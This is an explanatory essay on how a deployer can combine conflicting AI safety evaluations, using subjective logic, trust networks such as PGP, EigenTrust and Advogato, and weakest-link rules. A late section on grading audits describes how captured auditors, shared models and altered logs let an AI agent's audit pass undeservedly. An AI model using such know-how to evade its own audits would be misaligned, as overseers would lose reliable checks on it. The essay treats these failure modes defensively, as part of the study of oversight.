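The order of the calculation can also change the answer. If the deployer averages A with B and then averages the result with C, belief is 0.67, whereas averaging all three together gives 0.76. Van der Heijden and colleagues therefore needed formulas that combine all the opinions at once.

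### Discounting an evaluator's opinion

So far the deployer has fully trusted every evaluator. Discounting weakens an opinion according to how much the deployer trusts its source. That trust is itself an opinion, which the deployer might form from the evaluator's past record. In Jøsang's original rule, the deployer multiplies the source's belief and disbelief by its own belief in the source, and the remainder becomes uncertainty. The deployer therefore ignores a report from an evaluator it considers dishonest, rather than treating it as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

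Suppose the deployer's trust in C is (0.8, 0, 0.2), which is what eight correct past verdicts and no wrong ones would give. C's opinion then changes from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to

(0.8 × 0.2, 0.8 × 0.6, the rest) = (0.16, 0.48, 0.36)

Converting this back into counts with *p* = 2*b*/*u* and *n* = 2*d*/*u* gives 0.9 successes and 2.7 failures. C's eight scenarios now count as about 3.6, so a modest doubt about C has removed more than half of its evidence.

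How discounting affects the decision depends on which evaluator the deployer doubts. If the deployer trusts A and B completely and discounts only C, cumulative fusion gives a projected probability of 91%, up from 85%. Discounting the evaluator who found the problem makes the model look safer, even though discounting seems cautious.

The rule in Jøsang's 2016 book discounts C less. It multiplies C's belief and disbelief by the projected probability of the trust opinion, here 0.9, which leaves C with the weight of about 5.1 scenarios. The two rules differ most for a new evaluator with no record, which the original rule ignores, while the later rule halves its belief and disbelief.

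### The dispute over discounting

Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, argue that the original discounting rule is inconsistent with cumulative fusion, because fusion adds evidence while discounting multiplies opinions.

In their example, Alice's trust in Bob is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Bob runs experiments to test whether chocolate has medicinal qualities. He forms the opinion (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on Monday and, from separate experiments, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) on Tuesday. If Alice discounts each opinion and then fuses them, she gets (0.314, 0.341, 0.345). If she fuses the opinions first and then discounts the result, she gets (0.227, 0.324, 0.449). The two answers should match, because both calculations start from the same trust in Bob and the same opinions about chocolate.

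Škorić and colleagues trace the gap to double counting. Each discounted opinion includes the evidence behind Alice's trust in Bob, so discounting twice uses that evidence twice. The same flaw would let an evaluator gain influence by splitting up its report. With the trust above, C's eight scenarios count as 3.6 when reported together but 5.8 when reported separately. Users of subjective logic can avoid double counting by arranging the calculation so that each trust opinion appears only once, but when many parties vouch for one another, this can require discarding some of the links.

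They also object that evidence is lost. If the deployer's trust in an evaluator is (0.8, 0, 0.2), the evaluator's report can never count for more than eight scenarios from a fully trusted evaluator, even if it covers a million. Eight is the amount of evidence behind the trust itself. (The paper puts the limit at a quarter of that because of an algebra error.)

Their fix, evidence-based subjective logic, discounts the evidence directly. The deployer chooses a fraction between 0 and 1 based on its trust in the source, and multiplies both of the source's counts by it. If the fraction is the belief part of the trust, C's eight scenarios become 6.4 and its opinion becomes (0.19, 0.57, 0.24). Alice gets (0.36, 0.51, 0.13) whichever way she does the calculation. Splitting up a report no longer helps, and the ratio of successes to failures stays as the source reported it. Škorić and colleagues leave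 the choice of fraction open, but also suggest the square root of the belief part, or the projected probability for those who want to give a newcomer the benefit of the doubt.

Škorić and colleagues compared the rules on a small network in which one person's evidence about a statement reaches another through a chain of intermediaries. When the evidence against the statement grew from 90 observations to 900, the amount that reached the far end grew from 37 to 375 under the repaired rule and from 0.28 to 0.32 under the original. On a larger network, built from a file-sharing service's records, repeated application of the repaired rule settled within 47 rounds, while the original rule had not settled after 1,000. They acknowledge that neither test had a known right answer, so the results show only whether each rule behaves sensibly.

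Whether the repair is an improvement depends on why the deployer distrusts the evaluator. If C sometimes mislabels scenarios at random, it makes sense to scale down its counts while still letting a bigger test count for more. But if the deployer worries that C's grading software is broken, a million scenarios run through that software are no better than eight. The repaired rule would turn that million into 800,000 and leave the deployer almost certain of a result from an evaluator it only partly trusts. The original rule's limit prevents this. In AI evaluation, a flawed test seems a more serious risk than occasional labelling errors, which is a reason to keep some limit, even if the original rule sets it clumsily.

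Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, explicitly require that belief in a report never exceed belief in its source. Škorić and colleagues reject this requirement, arguing that a fixed share of unlimited evidence is still unlimited.

Cerutti and colleagues also tested discounting rules in a simulation with a known right answer. They created 50 agents, each with a random probability of answering truthfully. The agents first questioned their direct contacts between 2 and 29 times and formed opinions of them. One agent, the explorer, then estimated how truthful all the others were, relying on its contacts' opinions for agents it had not questioned. A contact that chose not to be truthful returned a random opinion. Over 12,500 explorations, they compared Jøsang's original discounting and cumulative fusion with four new discounting rules, each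 paired with a fusion rule that averages opinions and gives trusted sources more weight.

The best of the new combinations had a median error of 0.141 in the projected probability, against 0.144 for Jøsang's rules, a negligible difference for a deployer who will act on that probability. The other three did worse than Jøsang's, in one case with a median error of 0.163 against 0.145. When the experimenters measured the distance between whole opinions, including the uncertainty, the best new combination had a median of 0.415, against 0.585 for Jøsang's rules. But the correct opinion in this simulation always has zero uncertainty, so this measure favors any rule that reports less uncertainty. The agents lied independently of one another, so the simulation doesn't test how well the rules work when evaluators make the same mistake.

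### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's patient

Subjective logic grew out of Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). In this theory, a source divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of possible answers, such as "safe", "unsafe" and "safe or unsafe". Mass on "safe or unsafe" supports neither answer and corresponds to uncertainty in Jøsang's opinions.

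Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each mass from one by each mass from the other. A's 0.9 for "safe" contributes 0.18 to "safe" when multiplied by C's 0.2 for "safe", and another 0.18 when multiplied by C's 0.2 of uncertainty. But A's 0.9 for "safe" contradicts C's 0.6 for "unsafe", so the rule discards their product, 0.54, and scales up the rest to sum to 1. With all three evaluators, the rule discards 59% of the total mass and ends at about (0.98, 0.015, 0.005). A deployer who used the rule would be 98% confident of a safe response, although one of the three evaluators saw the model fail in six of eight scenarios.

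The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made this weakness famous with a medical example in a 1984 review of Shafer's book. One doctor thinks a patient has meningitis with probability 99% and a brain tumour with probability 1%. Another thinks the patient has concussion with probability 99% and a brain tumour with probability 1%. Each doctor rules out the other's main diagnosis, so the tumour is the only diagnosis both allow. Dempster's rule throws away 99.99% of the mass and concludes that the patient certainly has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

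Most of the fusion rules in subjective logic avoid this result. If the doctors have equal weight, the cumulative, averaging and weighted rules all give 49.5% each to meningitis and concussion and 1% to a tumour. Consensus-and-compromise fusion keeps the 1% that both doctors give to a tumour and puts 99% on "meningitis or concussion" without choosing between them. Constraint fusion gives the same result as Dempster's rule because it is that rule with base rates added. Van der Heijden and colleagues note that it essentially discards conflict.

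Herd and Burton (2024) report in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* that Jøsang defends Dempster's rule by arguing that people have applied it to the wrong situations. He regards it as a way to combine constraints. If two regulators each permit only certain uses of a model, and only one use is on both lists, that use is the right answer even if neither regulator likes it much. An evaluator's report isn't a constraint, because the evaluator may be wrong.

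Zadeh's example goes wrong partly because the doctors are completely certain. Multiplicative pooling also makes the tumour certain. If the deployer first discounts each doctor by 10%, Dempster's rule gives 47% each to meningitis and concussion, 1% to a tumour and 5% to uncertainty. So a deployer who uses either method should always allow for some chance that a report's source is mistaken.

### Uses in machine learning

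Herd and Burton used discounting to judge how far to trust a safety metric. They trained an image classifier on German traffic signs and looked at the signs that warn of construction sites, where a miss could be dangerous. The classifier recognised 470 of the 480 such signs in the test set, a recall of 98%. As an opinion this is (0.975, 0.021, 0.004), with a 95% interval from 95.6% to 99.1%. They then discounted the opinion by a measure of the classifier's calibration (how well its stated confidence matched its actual success). This widened the interval to between 94% and 99.4%, and they recommended assuming a recall of at most 94%.

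They then applied a discount for how much of the range of driving conditions the test images covered. When they assumed 90% coverage, the lower end of the interval fell to 70%. This step applies readily to A, B and C, whose scenarios may cover only part of what a deployer's customers will do. The calibration step is harder to justify, because the 470 successes and 10 misses are direct observations that would remain valid even if the classifier's stated confidence were very inaccurate. Herd and Burton say that further empirical work is needed to find out how well the discounted distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

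Other researchers have applied subjective logic to data labelling, which is close to the deployer's problem because several fallible judges assess the same item. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) turns each annotator's label into an opinion, discounts it by the annotator's reliability and fuses the discounted opinions cumulatively. In tests on artificial data with ten annotators, five possible labels and a range of reliabilities, the fused opinions scored 0.80 on F1, a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, while majority voting scored 0.60.

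The fused opinions had an advantage in that comparison because the method was given each annotator's reliability and majority voting was not. When Vasilakes and colleagues removed the least reliable annotators before the vote, majority voting rose to 0.84 and the fused opinions to 0.87. Most of the original gap came from knowing which annotators were reliable, not from the logic. On four real datasets, which lacked such complete information, the results were mixed. Classifiers trained on the fused opinions did slightly better than those trained on majority votes for medical sentences (0.757 against 0.749) and worse for judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.588 against 0.605). A deployer rarely knows its evaluators' reliability, so it should expect results closer to those on the real datasets.

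In *Quantifying Dataset Trustworthiness from Labeling Bias Using Subjective Logic*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues keep the majority label and use an opinion to express how much to trust it. If 46 of 50 people agree on what an image shows, the opinion has belief 46/52, disbelief 4/52 and uncertainty 2/52, or about 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04. With only five votes per image, the average uncertainty rises to 0.29. Belief fell and disbelief rose almost perfectly in step with disagreement among the annotators. This follows from the formula, which calculates belief and disbelief from the same votes, so it doesn't show that the opinions identify wrong labels. The paper leaves comparison with other methods to future work.

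*PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) attaches an opinion to every input and learned parameter of a neural network and carries these opinions through to the output. It uses averaging fusion in the network's layers because cumulative fusion would make the opinions in wide layers nearly certain just from the number of inputs. A deployer who used cumulative fusion to combine reports from a dozen evaluators with the same test software would become overconfident in the same way.

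### What a Beta distribution already contains

A Bayesian can fairly object that an opinion is just another way of writing a beta curve. An opinion from *p* successes and *n* failures, with base rate *a*, corresponds to Beta(*p* + 2*a*, *n* + 2(1 − *a*)), and converting in either direction loses nothing. The untested model has the flat curve Beta(1, 1), and the model with a thousand results has the narrow curve Beta(501, 501), so the width of the curve already separates ignorance from balanced evidence. Cumulative fusion is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule to independent counts when all the evaluators measure the same rate. In the example, it gives the same pooled curve as before, Beta(39, 7), which does not show the conflict among A, B and C.

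Defenders of subjective logic accept the equivalence. Van der Heijden and colleagues treat it as a strength because it ties opinions to ordinary statistics and answers a complaint that different versions of the logic had used different conversions. The remaining advantage of subjective logic is convenience. Three numbers are easier to present to a deployer than a curve, and someone who sees *u* = 0.36 is less likely to forget how little evidence there is than someone who sees only a probability of 34%.

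Discounting has a partial Bayesian justification too. Suppose there is an 80% chance that C's test measures the model's true rate of safe handling, and a 20% chance that the test is broken and equally likely to produce any score. From C's report alone, Bayes' rule then gives an average estimate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34% for the true rate. This equals the projected probability of C's discounted opinion, so Jøsang's original rule gives the correct average under these assumptions, though it only approximates the shape of the curve.

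The shape of the curve matters when evaluators conflict. Suppose we leave B out, and A's test also has a 20% chance of being broken, independently of C's. Results as far apart as A's 18 of 18 and C's 2 of 8 would be extremely unlikely if both tests worked, so Bayes' rule gives only about one chance in 700 that both do. There is a 44% chance that only A's test works, a 44% chance that only C's works, and an 11% chance that both are broken. The resulting curve has two separate peaks, one near 95% for the case where only A's test works and one near 30% for the case where only C's does.

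A single opinion can't represent a curve with two peaks, because an opinion built from successes and failures always corresponds to a Beta curve with one peak. If the deployer discounts A and C by the same 20% and fuses them cumulatively, it gets about (0.56, 0.25, 0.19), with a projected probability of 66%. That describes a mediocre model, which neither evaluator found. The deployer needs to learn something about the evaluators to determine which peak is right, because more scenarios from A and C wouldn't settle it.

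## Trusting evaluators because trusted parties vouch for them

A deployer that knows too little about evaluators A and C to choose between them can ask someone who knows them better. Few deployers could audit every evaluator's software, staff and past results, but most rely on the judgement of a few parties, such as a government institute or a testing firm they have used for years. In a web of trust, those parties vouch for others, who vouch for others in turn, and the deployer works out how far to trust an evaluator from the chains of vouching that lead to it. If each party vouches for ten others, a deployer that knows one party can reach up to 110 more in two steps.

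Trusting an organization's tests is different from trusting its recommendations. A laboratory that runs excellent biology tests may recommend any group its director once worked in. A trade association may know which evaluators are good even if it runs no tests itself. The discounting in subjective logic used the deployer's trust in C's own reports. If an institute recommends C, the deployer also has to consider how well the institute judges evaluators.

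### PGP's rule for accepting a key

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program from the 1990s, has the best-known web of trust. Its users need to know which encryption key belongs to whom, because if they encrypt a message with an impostor's key, the impostor can read it.

Suppose Alice meets Bob, checks his passport and signs his PGP key to vouch to others that it is his. Each user privately records how careful they think Alice is when she checks identities. As the Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* explains, PGP accepts Bob's key if one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people have signed it. GnuPG, a free version of PGP, also ignores any chain of more than five keys.

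For evaluators, a signature would mean that the signer has examined an organisation's methods and found that it tests competently. A deployer that fully trusted one institute would accept C on that institute's signature alone. If it trusted its contacts only marginally, it would need three of them to vouch for C. Those three should have examined C separately, because three endorsements that all rest on one accreditation visit are worth about as much as one.

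Hal Finney, who worked on early versions of PGP, pointed out in *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions* that when Alice signs Bob's key, she vouches for his identity but not for his care in signing other people's keys. A long chain of signatures is therefore useless to anyone who doesn't already know the people along it. Finney suggested using a separate signature to vouch for someone's care. PGP later added "trust signatures" with levels. At level 1, Alice tells those who trust her to accept Bob's signatures as they would her own. At level 2, Bob may also pass on that right. An attacker who steals the key at the top of such a hierarchy can vouch for anyone.

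### EigenTrust

EigenTrust gives every member of a network a score, rather than the yes or no that PGP's rule gives. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* for file-sharing networks where some members (peers) were handing out fake files.

Each peer rates every other by subtracting its bad experiences from its good ones, and counts any negative result as zero. It then divides its ratings by their total, so that everyone hands out exactly one unit of trust. Otherwise a dishonest peer could give its friends as much as it liked. A peer's score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the score of the peer that gave it. Because every score depends on the others, the algorithm starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. In each round, a fixed fraction *a* of the trust goes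 to a few peers that the designers trust from the start:

new score of *j* = (1 − *a*) × (sum over raters *i* of *i*'s score × *i*'s rating of *j*) + *a* × (*j*'s pre-trusted share)

Suppose a network has four parties, S, A, B and C, and the deployer trusts S, an institute that has checked some old reports by A and C. S upheld five of A's reports and rejected one, and upheld all four of C's that it checked. A and C therefore each get a rating of 4 and half of S's trust. A and B have rated only each other, and C has rated only S. Let *a* be 0.2, with S as the only pre-trusted party.

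| | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Round 2 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Round 3 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Final | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

In round 2, for example, B gets 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 from A, and A and C each get 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.08 from S. S gets 0.32 from C plus its fixed 0.20.

S rated A and C equally, yet A ends with nearly three times C's score. B, whom S has never rated, ends with more than twice C's. This happens because A and B keep passing trust to each other, while C passes its trust back to S. If A and B had rated nobody, the algorithm would have sent their trust back to S too, and A and C would each have scored 0.22 and B zero. If the deployer uses the scores to weight the three verdicts, "pass" gets 83% of the weight with the mutual ratings and 50% without them. A and B needn't be dishonest,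 since two organisations that often work together may know each other's work best.

The pre-trusted party limits the effect. If *a* were zero, A and B would eventually hold all the trust in the network. If it were 0.5, A's score would be only a third higher than C's, but the scores would reflect little beyond S's opinions.

Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of their ratings. A peer that has behaved badly gets the same zero as a peer nobody has dealt with, and the scores are relative, so two peers with equal scores could both be excellent or both be mediocre. This is a serious problem for a deployer, because A's 0.33 is not an error rate and so can't be used in Bayes' rule.

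In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, EigenTrust cut fake downloads to about 10% of the total, even when up to 70% of the peers were malicious. About 5% would have been bad anyway because of honest mistakes. The malicious peers acted separately, and the simulation assumed that the network computed the scores correctly. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues (2007) report that EigenTrust does well against three kinds of coalition but poorly against one in which two kinds of malicious peer work together.

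In another simulation, with no malicious peers, everyone downloaded from the highest-scoring peer available. Popular peers gained more trust and so became more popular, until one was on course to serve almost every request it could answer. Which peer this was varied between runs, so luck played a large part. Kamvar and colleagues spread downloads much more evenly by choosing peers at random in proportion to their scores, with a 10% chance of picking one with no score. If deployers all hired the best-recommended evaluator, they could produce the same concentration and would then have fewer separate opinions to combine.

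### Advogato's maximum flow

Raph Levien wanted a guaranteed limit on how many bad members could get into a network. He and Alexander Aiken proposed a method based on network flow in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (1998). In November 1999, he launched Advogato, a website where free-software developers certified one another and a similar calculation determined who could post.

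Advogato's calculation treats trust like water flowing from a few "seed" accounts along the certifications. An account's capacity depends on its distance from the seed. *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004) gives the capacities as 800 for the seed, 200 for accounts one or two steps away, 50 at three steps, and so on. Each account keeps one unit and can pass on the rest. Advogato then finds the maximum flow, which is the largest total that can reach accounts without exceeding any capacity, and accepts every account that receives its unit.

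If an honest member with a capacity of 50 mistakenly vouches for a bad account, and that account vouches for a thousand more, at most 49 of them are accepted. In general, the number of bad accounts accepted is at most the sum of (capacity − 1) over all the members who were fooled. A rule that accepted everyone within a few steps of the seed would have no such limit.

Ruderman found a gap in this guarantee. In his example, an attacker fools one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 distant members with a capacity of 1 each, which should let in at most 399 bad accounts. But if one of the attacker's accounts close to the seed certifies the 400 distant members, they become closer to the seed too. Their capacity rises to 25 each, and the limit rises to 9,999. Few attackers would get near that number, because the certifying account can pass on only 99 units and the rest would have to arrive by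 other routes. In a comment on Ruderman's blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, Matt Brubeck replied that the original proof holds if an attacker can only persuade members to vouch for bad accounts.

*Attack resistant trust metrics* (Levien, 2002) reports that the site had more than 1,000 active accounts and very little spam or trolling, and calls this strong anecdotal evidence that the method worked. But members did not always check whom they were certifying. Ruderman describes a fake account called "rms", supposedly belonging to the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman. The calculation accepted it after 288 users had certified it at the highest level. One of them suspected that it was fake and certified it anyway, as a tribute to Stallman. Evaluators might similarly vouch for a famous institution out of admiration, without having looked at its tests.

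### Global and personal scores

Advogato's membership decisions were global because the seed was fixed, so everyone saw the same result. EigenTrust's main scores are also global. PGP's results are personal. In Sequoia PGP's draft specification, *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2022), each user starts from their own trusted parties and uses certifications that may not be public. Advogato also calculated personal results to choose which members' diaries to show, treating each reader as the seed. Ruderman notes that this encouraged people to certify entertaining writers instead of competent developers, which made certifications less reliable as evidence of competence.

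The starting point can matter more than the calculation. If a second deployer in the four-party network starts from C instead of S and the ratings stay the same, C gets more weight than A (0.29 to 0.26), and the share of the evaluators' weight behind "pass" falls from 83% to 62%. A third deployer that starts from A gives 0.56 to A, 0.44 to B and nothing to C. It would ignore C's "fail" result because A and B have rated only each other.

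Global scores are easier to publish and dispute, but whoever chooses the seeds has power over every deployer that uses the scores. With personal scores, a badly chosen seed harms only the deployer that chose it, but a deployer that wants to launch a model can start from evaluators it expects to be lenient. As a compromise, Kamvar and colleagues suggest a weighted average of the global score and the user's own ratings. A deployer could also repeat the calculation with different seeds and treat any verdict that changes as unsettled.

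### What became of the PGP web

PGP's web of trust never connected most of its users. *PGP Web of Trust Statistics* found that in January 1996, only about a third of keys had a signature from any other key. *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) examined a December 2009 copy of the public key servers, which held 2.7 million keys. Only 325,410 valid keys, or 12%, had signed another key or carried a signature. The largest group in which every key could reach every other through a chain of signatures had about 45,000 keys.

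Even in that group, the average distance from a key to the others was between four and seven steps, and GnuPG allows no more than five keys in a chain. The best-connected key could reach about 40,000 others within that limit. Most keys had only one or two signatures, too few for anyone to accept them under the rule of three marginal signatures. The real web was probably even sparser. Users keep private how careful they think other signers are, so Ulrich and colleagues could count only the chains that would exist if everyone trusted every signer.

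The open design also made the web easy to vandalise. In 2019, someone added hundreds of thousands of signatures to two developers' keys. Neal (2019), writing for the Sequoia PGP project, explained that the main network of key servers delivered every signature along with the key, so anyone who fetched those two keys had to download tens of megabytes. The newer server keys.openpgp.org avoids the problem by not storing other people's signatures, but as anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) points out, this means it doesn't spread the web of trust.

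Smaller webs of trust have lasted longer, usually with someone maintaining them. The volunteers who build the Debian operating system rely on a curated set of keys, and Wolf and González Quiroga, in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, judge a fully decentralised web insufficient by itself. Linux kernel developers need signatures from two colleagues, and one person maintains all their keys by hand. According to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, the kernel's web works only if people publish whom they know, and the manual work would be hard to justify for hundreds of other projects. In October 2026, Reed, Gore and Montgomery, in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, proposed replacing it with credentials that prove someone is a real person without revealing more. These credentials would help against invented people but would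 not show that a real person is competent.

A web of trust among evaluators would be much smaller than PGP's, with perhaps a few dozen organisations, so a shortage of links should be easier to fix. Somebody would probably still need to maintain it.

### Whether trust can be passed on

The standard objection to all these schemes is that trust isn't transitive. If the deployer trusts S and S trusts C, it doesn't follow that the deployer should trust C. S may have worked with C on chatbots and know nothing about C's biology tests. Errors also build up along a chain. If each recommendation has a 90% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, all five recommendations in a chain of five will be right only 59% of the time. Distrust is even harder to pass on. Scuttlebutt Handbook's *Using Trust in Open Networks* holds that it is never transitive, and an evaluator distrusted by someone the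 deployer distrusts may still be a poor one.

Defenders mostly concede this objection but argue that trust can still pass along a chain if each party vouches for the next one's judgement as well as its work, everyone has the same task in mind, and trust weakens with each step. Finney proposed this, and PGP's trust signatures implement part of it. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (Song and Barber, 2026) likewise describes trust as dependent on context and transferable with some loss. EigenTrust is more vulnerable to the objection because it assumes that peers who share good files will also rate others honestly.

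There is some evidence that people tend to trust those whom their contacts trust. *Trust Assessment in Online Social Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a variant of subjective logic to predict how much one user trusted another from the links between them. Its predictions had F1 scores of 0.70 for Advogato and 0.75 for PGP. But a method that predicted the 288 certifications of the fake Stallman would also score well on this test. The test doesn't measure whether the trusted parties deserve that trust, which is what a deployer needs to know.

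Nor does vouching protect the deployer from errors that A and B share, even if S is right that both are careful.

### Importing other firms' code reviews

Two tools for the Rust programming language are closer to the deployer's situation, because their users vouch for reviews of a product. A Rust program may depend on hundreds of packages written by strangers, and no firm wants to read all that code.

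Mozilla's cargo-vet, released in 2022, lets a firm's engineers record that they have reviewed a particular version of a software package against a stated criterion, such as "safe to deploy". Other firms can import those records, so a package that Google has reviewed may need no further review at Mozilla. Mozilla deliberately limited imports to one step. If Mozilla imports Google's reviews, and Google imports another firm's, Mozilla gets only Google's own. This keeps every trust relationship direct, but each firm has to choose more firms to trust and keep them all under review.

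With cargo-crev, individual reviewers sign and publish their reviews, noting how thorough they were and how well they understood the code. They also state how much they trust other reviewers, and the tool follows these statements from person to person. This gives users access to more reviews than cargo-vet does, but a user may rely on a reviewer several steps away in this chain.

A deployer could copy several features of cargo-vet. Each cargo-vet review covers an exact version and a named criterion, and doing the same for safety reports would remove many of the apparent conflicts between them. A firm can also record that a version fails. If that record contradicts a passing review, the tool reports an error for someone to resolve instead of averaging the two.

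An imported safety report is also harder to check than an imported code review, and it goes out of date faster. Source code stays the same, and anyone who doubts a review can read the lines in question, but a deployer often can't get the model variant that an evaluator tested, let alone look inside it. Code reviewers can also save time by checking only what changed since the last version they approved. That is much riskier with an AI model, because a little extra training can change its behaviour on tasks the training wasn't meant to affect.

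### Proposals for AI evaluation

Recent proposals would build networks of evaluators from scratch. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), probably the most ambitious, proposes a way to audit the written reasoning of AI models without a central authority. The system breaks the reasoning into small pieces and sends each to ordinary programs, language models or human experts, depending on its difficulty. No auditor sees the whole, which protects the developer's secrets. Auditors commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's, and votes are weighted by the money each auditor has staked. Auditors who vote badly lose some of their stake, and a blockchain keeps the record.

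TRUST works more like a jury whose members post deposits than like a web of trust, because an auditor's influence comes from its stake and not from anyone's recommendation. This avoids the transitivity problem but gives richer auditors more weight. Deposits also do little about honest mistakes that auditors share. If most auditors use similar language models that miss the same problem, an auditor that notices it is in the minority and may be the one that loses money.

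Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the votes reach the correct result with up to 30% of participants acting maliciously. In their experiments, the system reached 72.4% accuracy, which they report as 4–18% above the alternatives, and it still worked with 20% of auditors corrupted. They also ran a study with 30 human participants. The experiments used benchmarks of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and writing, so they test whether a crowd of auditors can find faulty reasoning, not whether such a network could settle a dispute between organisations that ran different safety tests on one model. Huang and colleagues also prove that honest auditors will profit and dishonest ones will lose, but this proof relies on assumptions about costs and rewards that might not hold in a real market.

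*TrustChain Trust* (March 2026), a draft technical standard, is closer to Advogato. Both parties to an interaction sign a record of it, and trust flows through the network of records from seed parties whose score is fixed at 1. A deployer could use it for A, B and C only if evaluators had a history of signed dealings with one another. The deployer would also have to decide what it could infer from those dealings about the quality of a safety test, since two organisations can do business for years without either checking the other's results.

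## Letting the worst credible finding decide

With every method so far, enough passes can outweigh a fail. That suits questions about averages, such as how often a model gives a wrong answer, but many safety requirements are about whether a model can do something at all. If one competent evaluator gets a model to write working malware, the model has that ability, even if ten others tried and failed to show it.

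A fail can come with an example that other people can check, such as a prompt and the model's answer, while a pass means only that a search found nothing. In the running example, A and B ran 36 scenarios without a failure, but if C scored its six failures correctly, no number of clean runs can show that they didn't happen. One confirmed failure is enough to fail a model that must never help with a certain kind of attack, but if the model only has to handle 90% of scenarios safely, a large number of clean runs could still show that it does.

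Under a veto, one credible fail blocks deployment. The weakest-link rule takes the lowest grade or score as the combined result, so the rates of 100%, 100% and 25% from A, B and C combine to 25%. In argued adjudication, a fail blocks deployment until someone explains it, for instance by showing that C graded harmless answers as harmful. A deployer using the veto rule would reject the model today, while one using adjudication would first ask C for the transcripts of the six failures and ask A to run C's eight scenarios.

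### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, apply the weakest-link rule to the quality of a single audit. They grade audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three axes:

- **Principal** concerns who controls the auditor. An agent or team that reviews itself gets 0, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays gets 3.
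- **Substrate** concerns what the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system. The same model and software get 0, and tools with no learned component in common get 3.
- **Evidence** concerns who could have altered the records. The agent's own account gets 0, and records that even the provider could not have fabricated get 3.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades on the three axes. If a regulator's auditor uses the audited company's own model and relies on the agent's account of itself, the audit gets 3, 0 and 0, so its overall grade is 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that defeating one axis is enough to get an undeserved good report, because a captured auditor will approve anything, an auditor running the same model will miss what that model misses, and doctored logs can support any account of what happened.

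Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule by calculation on all 64 combinations of grades. For each combination, their model gives the chance that the audit finds and reports a fault that the agent missed. The model covers four types of fault, including a duplicate invoice and an operator who rewrites the logs. The lowest of the four chances is the worst case, which is what matters if an attacker can choose the fault. They put the worst case and each rule's score on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted how often the rule gave an audit too much or too little credit.

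| Rule for combining the three grades | Too much credit | Too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Minimum | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Credit only for full marks on all three | 0% | 35.9% |

A fifth rule, a weighted sum, gave too much credit in 90.6% of combinations. These figures are strong evidence against averaging, but they don't show that the minimum is best, since the product overstates less often. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the minimum because it understates less than the other cautious rules and because its grade shows which axis is weak. The rules rank audits about equally well, with rank correlations with the worst case of 0.69 for the minimum, 0.68 for the mean and 0.71 for the product.

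Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the model's parameters rather than measuring them. They assumed, for example, that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, and that a team reviewing itself contributes nothing. When they credited self-review with 20% instead, the mean ranked audits better than the minimum did (0.68 against 0.58). The model also favours cautious rules because it multiplies a factor for each axis, so one very low factor makes the whole result low and an average will look generous. The comparison therefore shows what follows from their assumptions, including their model of shared errors, and is not evidence about real audits.

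The model also has no term for false alarms, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, so an auditor that flagged everything would get a perfect score. This makes the model less useful for deciding whether C's fail is credible. An auditor's low grade is a better reason to doubt its pass than its fail. Sharing a model with the audited system makes an auditor more likely to miss faults, but not obviously more likely to report false ones, and a developer's own team has little motive to report a failure that never happened.

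### Between the minimum and the mean

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, treat the minimum as one end of an adjustable family of rules. The deployer sorts the scores from highest to lowest and gives a weight to each place. Equal weights produce the mean, and putting all the weight on the last place produces the minimum. A "pessimism" number runs from 0 for the maximum, through 0.5 for the mean, to 1 for the minimum. For three scores it is

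pessimism = (weight on the lowest) + ½ × (weight on the middle)

If the deployer splits the weight evenly between the middle and lowest scores, pessimism is 0.75 and the rates from A, B and C combine to 62.5%. The mean has a pessimism of 0.5 and gives 75%. Putting all the weight on the middle score also gives a pessimism of 0.5, but the combined rate is then 100%. Because pessimism alone doesn't determine the combined rate, a deployer should state its weights as well.

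Gilda and Gilda mainly demand that people declare which rule they use to combine scores instead of averaging by default. They recommend taking the minimum score for safety-critical decisions, and wherever failure on one dimension undermines the others. A helpful answer to someone planning a crime is still unsafe, so a high helpfulness score shouldn't make up for a low safety score. English and Spanish performance don't depend on each other in this way, so a less strict rule may suit them.

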